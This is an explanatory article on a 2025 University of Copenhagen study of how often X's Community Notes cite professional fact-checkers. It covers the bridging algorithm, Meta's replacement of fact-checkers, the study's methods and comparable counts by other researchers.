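# Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers? The 2025 study by Isabelle Augenstein and colleagues

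## Community Notes, professional fact-checkers and Meta's decision of January 2025

Community Notes is a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter, in which users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users vote on whether everyone should see them. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) concluded that such notes cannot replace professional fact-checking organisations, because good notes rely on them. They found that at least one in twenty English-language notes links to a professional fact-check. They called this reliance heavy, though other researchers have since called it minimal.

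All four authors worked at the University of Copenhagen. Nadav Borenstein and Greta Warren share first authorship, and Desmond Elliott is the third author. Isabelle Augenstein, the senior author, is known for work on explainable automated fact-checking, in which software judges a claim and gives reasons for its verdict. Borenstein and colleagues presented the study as a short paper at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna.

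### How a note reaches the public

Twitter started Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch and launched it publicly in October 2022. By 1 June 2026, some 1,408,000 people had written or rated at least one note, according to the current version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). Far fewer people write notes than rate them. About 40,000 users write one in a typical month, and since 2024 the most active 1% of authors have produced 36% of the notes that X published. X now also accepts notes written by AI, and a handful of automated writers account for most of the published ones.

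A contributor (a user enrolled in the programme) who finds a post misleading writes a few sentences of correction or context, usually with a link to a source, and ticks boxes to say what is wrong with the post. Newcomers first have to rate other people's notes until they reach a set "rating impact" score. A new note is visible only to other contributors, who mark it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Once it has at least five ratings, an algorithm can give it a status, and if the status is "helpful", the note appears under the post for every reader. Nobody on X's staff approves it. X publishes both the code and the data, so outside researchers can study the system in detail.

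### The bridging algorithm

The earliest version of Birdwatch simply counted votes: a note went up if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Any sufficiently organised group of like-minded users can deliver 84%. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter's own staff, described the replacement, a bridging algorithm, which rewards a note for winning over people who usually disagree. It works by predicting every rating with a short formula:

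$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the rating that user $u$ is expected to give note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The first term, $\mu$, is a general average across all raters and notes. The second, $i_u$, is the rater's leniency, since some people call nearly everything helpful. The third, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls these three general mood, contributor friendliness and note helpfulness. The last term represents shared viewpoint. Each rater and each note has a position on a line with zero in the middle, and the product of their positions is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

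The algorithm uses only the ratings, with no information about who is on the left or the right. It finds the values of all these terms that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. This penalty produces the bridging effect. It is five times as heavy on the note's helpfulness, $i_n$ (0.15), as on the viewpoint positions (0.03), so the algorithm attributes a good rating to shared viewpoint wherever it can and attributes only the remainder to the note's helpfulness. A note qualifies for publication when $i_n$ reaches 0.40. At −0.08 or below, its status is "not helpful", and between the two thresholds it is "needs more ratings".

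An invented example shows what this does to a one-sided note. Suppose there are two camps of raters, A at position +1 and B at position −1, all equally lenient, and a general average of 0.3. Three notes receive six ratings each. With those values held fixed, the formula and its penalties give these results:

| Note | Ratings received | Note's viewpoint position | Helpfulness score | Shown under the post? |
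|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Three from A and three from B, all "helpful" | 0 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Second | Three from A "helpful", three from B "not helpful" | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| Third | Six from A, all "helpful" | 0.58 | 0.12 | No |

For the second note, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for camp A and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for camp B. This matches the ratings, so the viewpoint term accounts for the whole disagreement and little is left over as helpfulness. The third note has unanimous approval and would have passed under the 84% rule, but it scores lowest here because all its raters come from camp A and their shared viewpoint could explain their votes. To score higher, it needs "helpful" ratings from camp B, since a thousand more from camp A would leave its score at 0.12.

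The real system estimates everyone's position at the same time, from more than 200 million ratings, and adds further checks to the basic formula. The 2022 version ran the calculation twice. Before the second run, it dropped raters whose early votes had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. That removed about half of the raters. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists later additions, including separate models for particular topics and groups of users, and a rule excluding any note whose viewpoint position is 0.5 or more from the centre. The third note above would fail that test too. Once published, a note stays up unless its score falls below 0.39, which is slightly lower than the score needed for publication.

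Some evidence suggests that bridging does what its designers wanted. In a survey that Twitter ran in December 2021, Democrats found the notes it selected about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans about ten points. But the score measures agreement between camps, not truth, so an accurate note that one camp dislikes will stay hidden. Using a single line is a further restriction. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two lines and found that the first corresponds to left and right, while the second seems to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that hardly split people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished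 notes may just be worse.

Most notes are never published. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% of notes written since January 2024 were rated helpful and 87.1% were still marked "needs more ratings". The remaining 3.5% or so had been rated not helpful. The "needs more ratings" label is a little misleading, since it covers both notes that hardly anyone has looked at and notes that many people have looked at but disagree on, like the second one in the table. The published share has broadly been falling since May 2024.

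### How professionals check a claim

Professional fact-checkers cannot examine everything, so they choose claims that evidence could disprove and that are spreading or matter to the public. In the week of Meta's announcement, PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, checked a Threads post claiming that 22 states would not certify the presidential election, and rated it "False". Fact-checkers gather evidence from documents, public data and interviews, reach a verdict, and write an article that sets out their reasoning and sources. Editors review the article, often several times, before publication.

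Borenstein and colleagues write that Community Notes contributors are anonymous and may argue however they like, whereas fact-checkers have to persuade with credible evidence in a fairly standard format. They add that a note answers one post, while a fact-checking article often addresses a more general claim that may appear in many posts, so other people can reuse the article. Many fact-checking organisations also belong to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies them against a code of principles. Certification rules out party affiliation and policy advocacy, and members are reassessed every year.

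### What a fact-check did to a Facebook post

Meta, then called Facebook, began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016. Its third-party fact-checking program still operates outside the United States. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, software identifies posts likely to be false from signals such as user reports and disbelieving comments, and Meta may show these posts lower in people's feeds before anyone has checked them. Fact-checkers choose from these posts or find their own, and rate them False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. Meta wrote the definitions of these ratings, but says in *Content ratings fact-checkers use* that it does not change fact-checkers' ratings.

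Meta then attaches a notice to the post so that people can read the fact-check, warns users who are about to share it, and puts the same notice on identical or nearly identical copies. It drastically reduces the distribution of False and Altered posts, and reduces that of Partly False posts somewhat less. It rejects advertisements with any of these ratings. It also stops recommending accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered material and stops them from earning money from their posts. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* exempts opinion, unless it rests on false information, and anything politicians say from all these measures.

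A note is a milder measure. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, a published note is a label at the bottom of the post, and Meta repeats it on identical or nearly identical posts if enough contributors agree. The label does not affect who sees the post or how far it spreads, and the author is not penalized. Advertisements are not eligible for notes, but politicians' posts are, which makes notes broader than fact-checking in one important respect. X is slightly harsher. Its owner, Elon Musk, announced in October 2023 that authors would stop earning advertising revenue from posts with notes.

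### The announcement and the reply

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted a five-minute video about content moderation. Hendrix (2025) published a transcript the same day in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. The first change Zuckerberg announced was to "get rid of fact checkers and replace them with community notes", starting in the United States.

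Zuckerberg gave two main reasons. First, he argued that Meta's moderation systems made mistakes, and that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. Second, he called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they had created. He also described the recent elections as a cultural tipping point towards free speech. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, repeated the charge of bias on television that day, though he said the programme had been "well-intentioned at the outset". The decision ended Meta's contracts with ten American partners, including PolitiFact, where Catalanello and Sanders (2025) reported the news. When reporters asked Donald Trump, then president-elect, whether Zuckerberg was responding to threats Trump had made against him, Trump replied, "Probably, yeah."

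Two days later, the International Fact-Checking Network rejected both charges in *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025). On censorship, the signatories pointed out that they had never had the power to remove posts or accounts, and that Meta's staff decided what a rating would lead to. Some of them had suggested less intrusive labels over the years, but Meta had not adopted them. In *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact* (Sanders, 2025), PolitiFact's editor-in-chief likewise wrote that she did not recognise the censorious programme Meta was describing. This is a fair answer on the question of responsibility, but a post rated False still lost most of its audience, and the user who posted it may not have cared much which of the two organisations had designed the penalty.

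The network answered the charge of bias by pointing out that Meta itself had required every partner to pass IFCN verification and had praised how strict it was. That is awkward for Meta, but it leaves open whether the partners' choice of claims leaned to one side, and the signatories offered no count of ratings by party. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. Even so, Catalanello and Sanders cite a 2024 experiment in which warning labels reduced belief in false news by nearly 13%, and sharing of it by nearly 17%, among people who distrusted fact-checkers.

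Borenstein and colleagues observe that Meta's decision implies that fact-checking and notes are independent of each other and in opposition. The network had already disputed that they are in opposition, since nothing prevents a platform from running both. Their independence is harder to judge without data. Meta requires every note to link to a supporting source, which somebody has to produce. In its opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, gives this dependence on reliable outside information as one reason to doubt how much notes can do about harmful misinformation. If the sources are often fact-checks, a platform that stops paying fact-checkers also weakens its notes. X's public data made it possible to count how often notes cite fact-checks.

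## How the study was done and what it found

X publishes the text of every note, along with its current status and the boxes its writer ticked. Borenstein and colleagues downloaded all of the roughly 1.5 million notes written between 28 January 2021 and 6 January 2025, the day before Zuckerberg's video. Raters had found 135,000 of these notes helpful and 51,000 not helpful. The other 1.3 million had no verdict.

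### From 1.5 million notes to 664,000

Borenstein and colleagues wanted to study English-language notes that correct misinformation, so they applied three filters. One used language-detection software to remove 526,000 notes in other languages. The authors did not know public debate in other countries well enough to judge those notes, and they did not want to depend on machine translation. They list this exclusion among the study's main limitations and warn that their conclusions lean towards the English-speaking world.

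They next dropped 268,000 notes on posts "classified by the community" as not misleading. That wording is a little off, because each note's writer chooses the label, without a vote. X's documentation for automated note writers shows that every submission must classify the post as either misleading or not misleading. Writers who choose the second label are in effect arguing that the post needs no correction. Their notes made up more than a quarter of the English notes, so the study's percentages cover only notes that object to a post.

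The last filter removed 44,000 notes containing the word "ad", "spam" or "phishing", leaving about 664,000. Such a broad filter would remove a note about a misleading campaign ad as well as notes about dodgy online shops.

### Sorting the links

A program then pulled every web address out of these notes (one note can contain several) and put each address into one of 13 categories, such as news, government, academic, social media and fact-checking. It worked through five steps in order and stopped at the first one that gave an answer:

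1. If the address belongs to a fact-checker on a list the authors had drawn up by hand, it counts as fact-checking. The list has 48 entries, including PolitiFact, Snopes, Full Fact and the fact-checking site of the news agency AFP.
2. Otherwise, if "fact-check" or some variant of it appears in the address, it also counts as fact-checking. This mostly catches the fact-checking desks of news organisations such as the Associated Press, whose fact-checks sit on the same website as their ordinary news.
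3. Otherwise, if the website is one of the 100 most common in the notes, it gets the category that the authors gave it by hand.
4. Otherwise, GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, chooses a category from the website's name.
5. If the model fails or invents a category, the address is "unknown".

The order of the steps matters in a few cases. The authors hand-labeled Lead Stories, an American fact-checker, as news, but it counts as a fact-checker because step 1 comes first. The steps assigned a category to 95% of the addresses.

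The method can overcount fact-checks. The list includes the entire websites of The Journal, an Irish news outlet, and RMIT University in Melbourne, because both have run fact-checking units. Read literally, the method would count any news story or course page from those sites as a fact-check. Step 2 can also overcount. One example note in Borenstein and colleagues' paper cites an article from Pinkvilla, an Indian entertainment site, on whether the footballer Virgil van Dijk had really tweeted about supporting Manchester United. The note counts as having a fact-checking source because the article's address contains "fact-check", though few people would consider Pinkvilla a professional fact-checker.

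The method can also undercount. The archiving site archive.ph gives saved pages short coded addresses, so a saved PolitiFact article would be counted under "database". If a contributor reads a fact-check but links only to the documents behind it, the fact-check isn't counted. Borenstein and colleagues present their count as a minimum, which is fair given this unlinked borrowing, but because the method also overcounts, the true number could be lower.

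### One note in twenty

At least 5% of the 664,000 notes cite a fact-checking source. The share is 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among notes rated not helpful. Borenstein and colleagues suspect that an earlier estimate of the overall share, 1.2%, was low because it used a narrower definition of fact-checking.

These shares can be used to estimate how a note fares if it cites a fact-check. Since 7% of helpful notes cite one, compared with 5% of all notes, a note that does so is 7/5, or 1.4, times as likely as the average note to be rated helpful. By the same reasoning, it is about a fifth as likely to be rated not helpful. These ratios are rough because the shares are rounded to whole percentages, but a later count in all languages found differences in the same direction. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold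 and Marselo, 2025) reports that 12.7% of notes citing IFCN members were rated helpful, compared with 8.1% of other notes, and that 1.2% were rated not helpful, compared with 3.8%.

This does not show that adding the link makes a note more successful. Fact-checkers choose claims that evidence can settle, so a fact-checked post may be easier to correct in a way that both camps accept. Careful contributors may also be more likely to look for fact-checks. Separating these explanations would require comparing notes on the same post, or at least notes by the same writer, and Borenstein and colleagues did neither.

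A link to a fact-check doesn't always mean that the note's writer needed it. In another example printed in the paper, a user had called Community Notes the only good thing Elon Musk had added to Twitter. The note's writer pointed out that the program, then called Birdwatch, existed before Musk owned the company, and linked to both Twitter's 2021 announcement and a Reuters fact-check. The note counts as having a fact-checking source, but the announcement would have been enough to support it.

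### What raters thought of the sources

A note's status is a crude measure because most notes never get a verdict, so Borenstein and colleagues also looked at individual ratings. They selected 20,000 notes that at least 50 people had rated, half with a fact-checking source and half without, and averaged each note's ratings. Notes with a fact-checking source generally had higher average ratings.

Raters can tick reasons for their verdict on a note. When a note cited a fact-checker, raters were more likely to say that its sources were good, but also more likely to say that its sources were missing or unreliable. Both can be true because different people tick the two boxes.

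Borenstein and colleagues do not explain this result, but they print nine notes that drew the complaint. One consists of the word "unfounded" and a link to Snopes, and another says only that the claim was "ruled mostly false", with a link to PolitiFact. A rater could reasonably object that readers of these notes have to take the fact-checker's word for it. Others are more careful. One, on a report about American weather stations, explains that the report looked at a small sample of volunteer-run stations and ignored the more sophisticated automated ones. Three of the nine concern Covid vaccines, and others deal with Ashley Biden's diary and the claim that Obama spied on Trump's campaign. On subjects like these, some raters probably object to the fact-checker itself. That would fit with the distrust of fact-checkers among Republicans in the survey that Twitter's staff cited, but nine examples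 are too few to show how much of the effect comes from distrust and how much from notes that explain too little.

If distrust is a large part of it, citing a fact-checker can lose a note some of the approval it needs, because the bridging algorithm requires support from both camps. The higher average ratings suggest that citing one usually helps more than it hurts, but an average over 20,000 notes could hide subjects on which it hurts more.

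### Which posts attract fact-checks

Borenstein and colleagues wanted to find out what kinds of posts lead contributors to cite fact-checkers, but X does not include the posts in its public files. They sampled 3,500 helpful notes with a fact-checking source and another 22,000 helpful notes at random, then collected the text of the corresponding posts from the web. They had no access to the posts for all other notes. Many of the sampled posts depended on pictures or video, used internet slang that was hard to interpret, or made little sense out of context, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits the accuracy of their analysis. Because the sample contains only published notes, it also leaves out every post on which the two camps failed to agree about a note.

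Borenstein and colleagues sorted the posts and their notes into 13 topics with a zero-shot classifier, a language model that categorises text using only the category names, without labelled examples. Notes cited fact-checking sources more often on posts about health, science and scams, and less often on posts about technology and sports. In their introduction, the researchers also list politics as a topic with higher reliance on these sources, but they do not mention it when they report the results.

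The authors checked the classifier by hand and found it right in 90% of cases. Most of its errors involved technology. For example, it labelled a note saying that an image was made with AI as "technology", whatever the image showed. Contributors can often expose a fake image by linking to the original, without a fact-check, so some of the shortage of fact-checks on "technology" posts may be a shortage on posts with fake images. The finding on scams also calls for caution, because the earlier filter had removed any note that mentioned spam or phishing.

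Note writers also tick boxes to say why a post is misleading, which gives a second way to examine the same question without a classifier. X's short list of reasons includes factual errors, disputed claims presented as fact, missing context, altered media, outdated information and satire that people might take seriously. Notes citing fact-checkers were more common when the writer had ticked a factual error or an unverified claim presented as fact, and less common for outdated information and satire.

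Two of the printed examples show the difference. One post claimed that Thailand would be the first country to declare its contract with Pfizer void, leaving the company responsible for all vaccine injuries. Refuting that required asking the Thai authorities. The Associated Press had done so, and an official at the National Vaccine Institute said there was no such plan. The note cites the agency's article. Another post used a map of California to argue that Joe Biden had won only around San Francisco. The map was from Ronald Reagan's re-election in 1984, and the contributor needed only a link to Wikipedia to show this.

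### Conspiracy theories and broader narratives

Borenstein and colleagues expected note writers to rely more on fact-checkers when a claim belongs to a larger story. A writer can correct the date of a photograph in a sentence, but a claim of this kind is harder to answer in a short note. The researchers distinguish conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Michelle Obama is a man, from "broader narratives", which are recurring misinformation that need not involve a plot. Their example of the second is the false claim that most immigrants remain dependent on welfare. They report the two categories together and say that each shows similar trends separately.

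Augenstein and colleagues began by labeling 400 pairs of posts and notes by hand. They marked whether each post belonged to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory, and how the note responded, such as by supplying missing context, discrediting the post's source, or linking to an official document. Notes on posts tied to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory were much more likely to include a fact-checking link. Notes on other posts more often added missing context or attacked the credibility of the source. Notes that cited fact-checkers mostly did so to discredit a source or supply scientific evidence, and rarely to fill in context.

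Borenstein and colleagues admit that 400 pairs is a small sample, and they had formed the hypothesis before labelling the pairs themselves. They say they would like to use outside annotators in future to label more pairs and bring in other perspectives.

To get a larger sample, they had GPT-4o label 8,000 pairs, half of them with a fact-checking source. Their instructions listed 20 theories and narratives, from flat earth and chemtrails to climate change and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, plus "other". A post about a single event counted only if it was connected to a known conspiracy theory or to "major topics" of public debate. This wide definition covers a good deal of ordinary political misinformation.

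Two of the authors independently labelled 100 pairs to test the model. Their agreement rate was 0.88, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. Measured against the settled labels, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.85. This score combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of pairs labelled "narrative" that really are narratives, and recall is the share of real narratives that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

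$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect score is 1. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot score well by labelling everything a narrative (perfect recall, poor precision) or by labelling only the most obvious cases (high precision, poor recall). Borenstein and colleagues give only the combined score, so 0.85 could mean 0.85 on both measures, or precision of 0.95 with recall of 0.77. They call it strong for a difficult task, which seems right, since the two humans did not always agree either.

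The 8,000 pairs divide as follows:

| | With a fact-checking source | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative or conspiracy theory | 22% | 11% |
| Other | 28% | 39% |

Borenstein and colleagues compare the percentages within each row of this table. In the top row, 22% is twice 11%, so they write that pairs tied to a narrative are "twice as likely" to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. In the bottom row, 28% is nearly 30% less than 39%.

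Augenstein and colleagues balanced the sample so that half the pairs cite a fact-checker, although only about 7% of helpful (published) notes do. The table can therefore show that narratives and fact-checks tend to occur together, but its rows do not give real-world rates. The wording of the top row is easy to misread, because 22 of the 33 sampled notes on narratives cite a fact-checker, but this does not mean that two-thirds of all notes on narratives do.

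A short calculation, which is not in the paper, recovers approximate rates. The columns are still usable, because balancing changed how many notes of each kind were in the sample but not what those notes were about. Among pairs with a fact-checking source, 22 out of 50, or 44%, concern a narrative. Among pairs without one, 11 out of 50, or 22%, do. Now take 10,000 published notes, of which 7%, or 700, cite a fact-checker and 9,300 do not. Applying 44% to the 700 and 22% to the 9,300 gives:

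| | With a fact-checking source | Without one | Total | Share with a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative or conspiracy theory | 308 | 2,046 | 2,354 | 13% |
| Other | 392 | 7,254 | 7,646 | 5% |
| All published notes | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 | 7% |

About 13% of published notes on conspiracy theories and broader narratives link to a fact-checker, compared with about 5% of other published notes. Because the 7% is rounded, the first figure could be anywhere from 12% to 14%. Notes on narratives are therefore about two and a half times as likely to link to a fact-checker, rather than "twice" as the paper says. But 13% is still much lower than a reader might infer from the original table.

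The method may also exaggerate the difference. GPT-4o read each note along with the post, and notes normally contain their links. Borenstein and colleagues do not mention removing these links, so a Snopes address may have made the model more likely to apply the conspiracy theory label. Their definition of a conspiracy theory is also slightly circular, because they drew their criteria partly from the Associated Press and FactCheck.org, which both publish fact-checks. Contributors can more easily find a fact-check for a claim that fact-checkers have already listed as a conspiracy theory. Borenstein and colleagues do raise the related worry that their outlook as scientists from Western countries may have affected what they counted as a conspiracy theory. On the other hand, random labelling mistakes would mix the two groups and make the measured difference too small. The direction of the result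 is probably right, since the hand-labelled pairs agree with it, but its size is less certain.

### The authors' conclusion

Borenstein and colleagues conclude that effective community moderation depends on professional fact-checking far more than earlier work reported. They describe the two as "deeply interconnected" because fact-checkers do in-depth research that amateurs cannot, and notes bring that research to a wider public. They therefore predict that cutting fact-checkers' funding will make notes worse, especially on high-stakes claims linked to broader narratives.

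In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that "high-quality community notes cannot be produced independently of professional fact-checking". The data do not establish this. Most notes that raters found helpful have no fact-checking link, and counting links cannot establish what the writers who included one would have done without it. Some would have found the same facts elsewhere, as with the note about Birdwatch, but others, like the writer of the note on Thailand's vaccine contract, might have had nothing to cite.

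Borenstein and colleagues softened their summary a little between the preprint of February 2025 and the conference version that July. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that successful community moderation "heavily relies" on professional fact-checking. In the published abstract, they dropped "heavily" and added that citizen and professional fact-checking are "deeply intertwined". The main figures did not change. In the conference version, they also reported the topic classifier's 90% accuracy, which they had described only as satisfactory in the preprint, and acknowledged a similar analysis of notes from 2024 by Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation. The main addition is a paragraph in which they argue that neither notes nor professional fact-checkers are enough on their own. They suggest that notes could alert fact-checkers to claims worth investigating, and that fact-checkers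 could help resolve disputes over unpublished notes.

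## How far notes depend on fact-checkers

In February 2025, Borenstein and colleagues found links to fact-checkers in 5% of notes and called the reliance heavy. In December 2025, Stewart and colleagues found such links in 3.2% of notes from around the world and called the reliance "minimal". The figures are closer than these descriptions suggest, and most of the gap probably comes from which notes each team left out.

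### Five counts

The 1.2% figure that Borenstein and colleagues set out to correct comes from *Who Checks the Checkers?* by Kangur, Chakraborty and Sharma (2024). Kangur and colleagues took the 500 sources that notes cited most often up to January 2024 and kept the 182 for which they could find ratings of political bias and factual accuracy. Those 182 sources had 990 distinct web addresses, since one source can have several, such as the desktop and mobile versions of Wikipedia. Twelve of the 990 belonged to fact-checkers, which gives 1.2%. The figure is therefore a share of web addresses, each counted once however often notes cited it, although Borenstein and colleagues describe it as a share of the links used in notes.

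This undermines the claim in the preprint's abstract that notes cite fact-checkers "up to five times more than previously reported". The arithmetic is also slightly off, since 5% divided by 1.2% is 4.2, and the 7% for helpful notes divided by 1.2% is 5.8. Neither ratio means much, because one number is a share of notes and the other is a share of addresses.

Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, found that 3.34% of the links in notes from October 2022 to June 2023 led to fact-checkers. They left out notes that nobody had rated and shortened each link to the name of the website, so a fact-check by the Associated Press probably counted as news. The share of notes with a fact-checking link tends to be higher than the share of links, because many notes contain several links. Their data had at least 1.2 links per note,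 so about 4% of notes would have had a fact-checking link if no note had more than one such link.

Maldita's *Faster, trusted, and more useful* (2025) reports that 3.7% of notes from 2024, across all languages, linked to fact-checkers. Maldita, itself a fact-checker with an obvious interest in the result, counted links to 179 organisations certified by the IFCN or its European counterpart. If a news outlet's fact-checking desk had no web address of its own, Maldita counted every link to the outlet, which raises the percentage.

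| Count | Result | Share of what | What counts as a fact-checker | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangur and colleagues | 1.2% | 990 distinct web addresses | Rated sources labelled as fact-checkers | January 2021 to January 2024 |
| Solovev and Pröllochs | 3.34% | All links in 41,128 notes with at least one rating | Whole websites labelled as fact-checkers | October 2022 to June 2023 |
| Borenstein and colleagues | 5% | 664,000 English notes that object to a post | 48 listed sites, plus any address containing "fact-check" | January 2021 to January 2025 |
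| Maldita | 3.7% | 1,175,837 notes in all languages | 179 certified organisations | 2024 |
| Stewart and colleagues | 3.2% | 671,358 notes in all languages | 185 IFCN members | September 2024 to June 2025 |

Filtering probably explains most of the difference between the 3.2% that Stewart and colleagues got and the 5% that Borenstein and colleagues got. Borenstein and colleagues removed about 312,000 English notes before they counted, and most of these argued that the post was not misleading. A contributor who thinks a post is obviously a joke, for example, has little reason to look for a fact-check. Language does not explain the difference, because the share among English notes in the newer data is also 3.2%.

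Five per cent of the 664,000 notes left after filtering is about 33,000. If none of the removed notes cited a fact-checker, the share of all 976,000 English notes citing one would be 3.4%, close to 3.2%. Some removed notes must have cited one, so the true figure would be a little higher, and the looser definition of a fact-checker could account for the remaining difference. The different periods may also matter, but these counts are not enough to distinguish a change over time from a change in method. The filtered 5% is more relevant to whether corrections depend on fact-checkers, since the removed notes mostly weren't corrections.

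Maldita points out that fact-checkers are the third most cited source in notes, behind X and Wikipedia (8%) and ahead of YouTube (2.9%). This ranking overstates their prominence because it compares the combined total for 179 organisations with the totals for single websites. News outlets combined in the same way would rank far ahead of them, since media outlets made up half of all links in Solovev and Pröllochs's data. Lucas Graves, who studies fact-checking at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, nevertheless told Poynter (2025), the journalism institute that houses the IFCN, that contributors "clearly rely heavily on fact-checking".

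"Minimal" describes the average note's dependence on fact-checkers better than "heavily" does. Even among the notes that Borenstein and colleagues kept, about 95% contain no link to a fact-checker. "Heavily" could apply only to particular kinds of notes, such as those about conspiracy theories, or to notes in particular languages.

### Differences between languages

Borenstein and colleagues studied only English notes, so they could not tell whether notes in other languages follow the same pattern. The table gives Stewart and colleagues' results for the ten languages with more than 100 notes citing an IFCN member.

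| Language | Notes citing an IFCN member | As a share of all notes | Published, all notes | Published, notes citing an IFCN member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,305 | 3.2% | 7.8% | 13.8% |
| Spanish | 2,092 | 3.3% | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| French | 1,841 | 5.3% | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Portuguese | 1,412 | 3.4% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Japanese | 990 | 1.7% | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| German | 519 | 3.5% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
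| Italian | 360 | 11.2% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Turkish | 312 | 2.1% | 16.5% | 26.0% |
| Polish | 142 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Hebrew | 106 | 1.8% | 12.0% | 17.9% |

Italian contributors cite fact-checkers about three and a half times as often as English-speaking ones. Arabic notes have the lowest rate, at 1.4%, though that figure represents only 32 notes.

Having a fact-checker in the same language does not fully explain these differences. Danish has one IFCN member, but no Danish note in the data cites any member. Norwegian also has one, and 6.7% of Norwegian notes cite an IFCN member, usually that one. Outside English, 30.6% of the notes that cite an IFCN member link to at least one that publishes mainly in another language. Among the Italian notes, only 23.9% link to an Italian-language organisation. Even so, Maldita found that Facta, an Italian fact-checker, was the second most cited site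 in Italian notes in 2024. Both findings can be true if Italian contributors spread their links over many sites.

### Publication rates

Like Stewart and colleagues, Maldita found that X publishes notes more often when they cite a fact-checker. X published 8.3% of all notes, 12% of those citing a certified fact-checker, and 15.2% of those citing a European one. Maldita also found that the median time between the original post and a published note was 90 minutes shorter for notes with such a link. One possible reason is that old hoaxes come back, and a contributor who recognises one can link to an existing article straight away.

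Stewart and colleagues call Italian an exception because its notes did slightly worse with a fact-checking source, but their figures show the same for Portuguese and Polish. None of these differences is good evidence that citing a fact-checker hurts a note's chances of publication. The Italian difference amounts to about four notes out of 360, and the Polish one to less than a single note. But the lack of a benefit in Italian looks real. If Italian notes with a fact-checking source had shown the same improvement as English ones, X would have published about 50 of the 360, but it published 25. Stewart and colleagues wondered whether foreign-language sources put raters off, but 55% of the Japanese notes citing an IFCN member also used a foreign-language source, and Japanese notes had one of the largest gains.

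Solovev and Pröllochs partly tested whether easier claims and more careful writers explain the better results. They modelled the share of "helpful" votes each note received, adjusting for the note's length, readability and tone, the poster's follower count, and whether the post was political. The odds of a helpful vote were still 1.41 times as high for notes that linked to a fact-checker. That would raise a 60% share of helpful votes to about 68%.

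The adjustment is incomplete because the model classifies topics only as political or not and doesn't account for who wrote the note. Fact-checks also look less special because, in the same model, links to social media posts did almost as well, at 1.39, while links to scientific literature did worse than average, at 0.88. Raters may just like a source that settles the matter as soon as they open it, such as the original of a doctored photo or an article with "false" in its headline.

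### From citing to needing

Even a perfect count of links would not show how many notes depend on fact-checkers, because some contributors use a fact-check without linking to it and others cite one they did not need.

Fact-checkers could also be writing some of these notes themselves, and the links in those notes would not show that volunteers rely on fact-checkers. The effect is probably small. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025), a survey of 141 member organisations, 2.9% said they took an active part in Community Notes and another 19.4% said they took part occasionally. However, Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy programme at Poynter, has urged fact-checkers to sign up and leave notes with their links, so future counts may be harder to interpret.

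The language data suggest that individual fact-checkers are often replaceable. An Italian contributor who cannot find an Italian fact-check can often use a foreign one, so the closure of a single organisation might have little effect on notes. Claims about local politics are probably an exception, because nobody abroad will have checked them. A closure would also matter more for notes in a language like Norwegian, in which only one IFCN member publishes, than in English, in which 59 do.

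### Meta's money

In *The role of fact-checkers in X's Community Notes*, Canetta argues that if Meta ends its programme outside the United States, the damage to fact-checkers will also harm notes on X. Canetta works for Facta and so has an interest in the matter, but Borenstein and colleagues predict the same thing, and the Oversight Board has raised a similar concern. The prediction will come true only if fact-checkers depend on Meta's money, losing it reduces their work, and notes get worse as a result.

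There is good evidence that many fact-checkers depend on Meta. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 projects in Meta's programme in early 2025, about a third of those active worldwide. In the IFCN's survey for 2024, about 36% of the organisations that answered got at least half of their revenue from the programme, and 27% got none. The IFCN also reports that Meta supplied an average of 45.5% of revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025. These averages are hard to interpret because the shares for all sources of income add up to 172% for 2024 and 128% for 2025, so they can't be averages over all the organisations.

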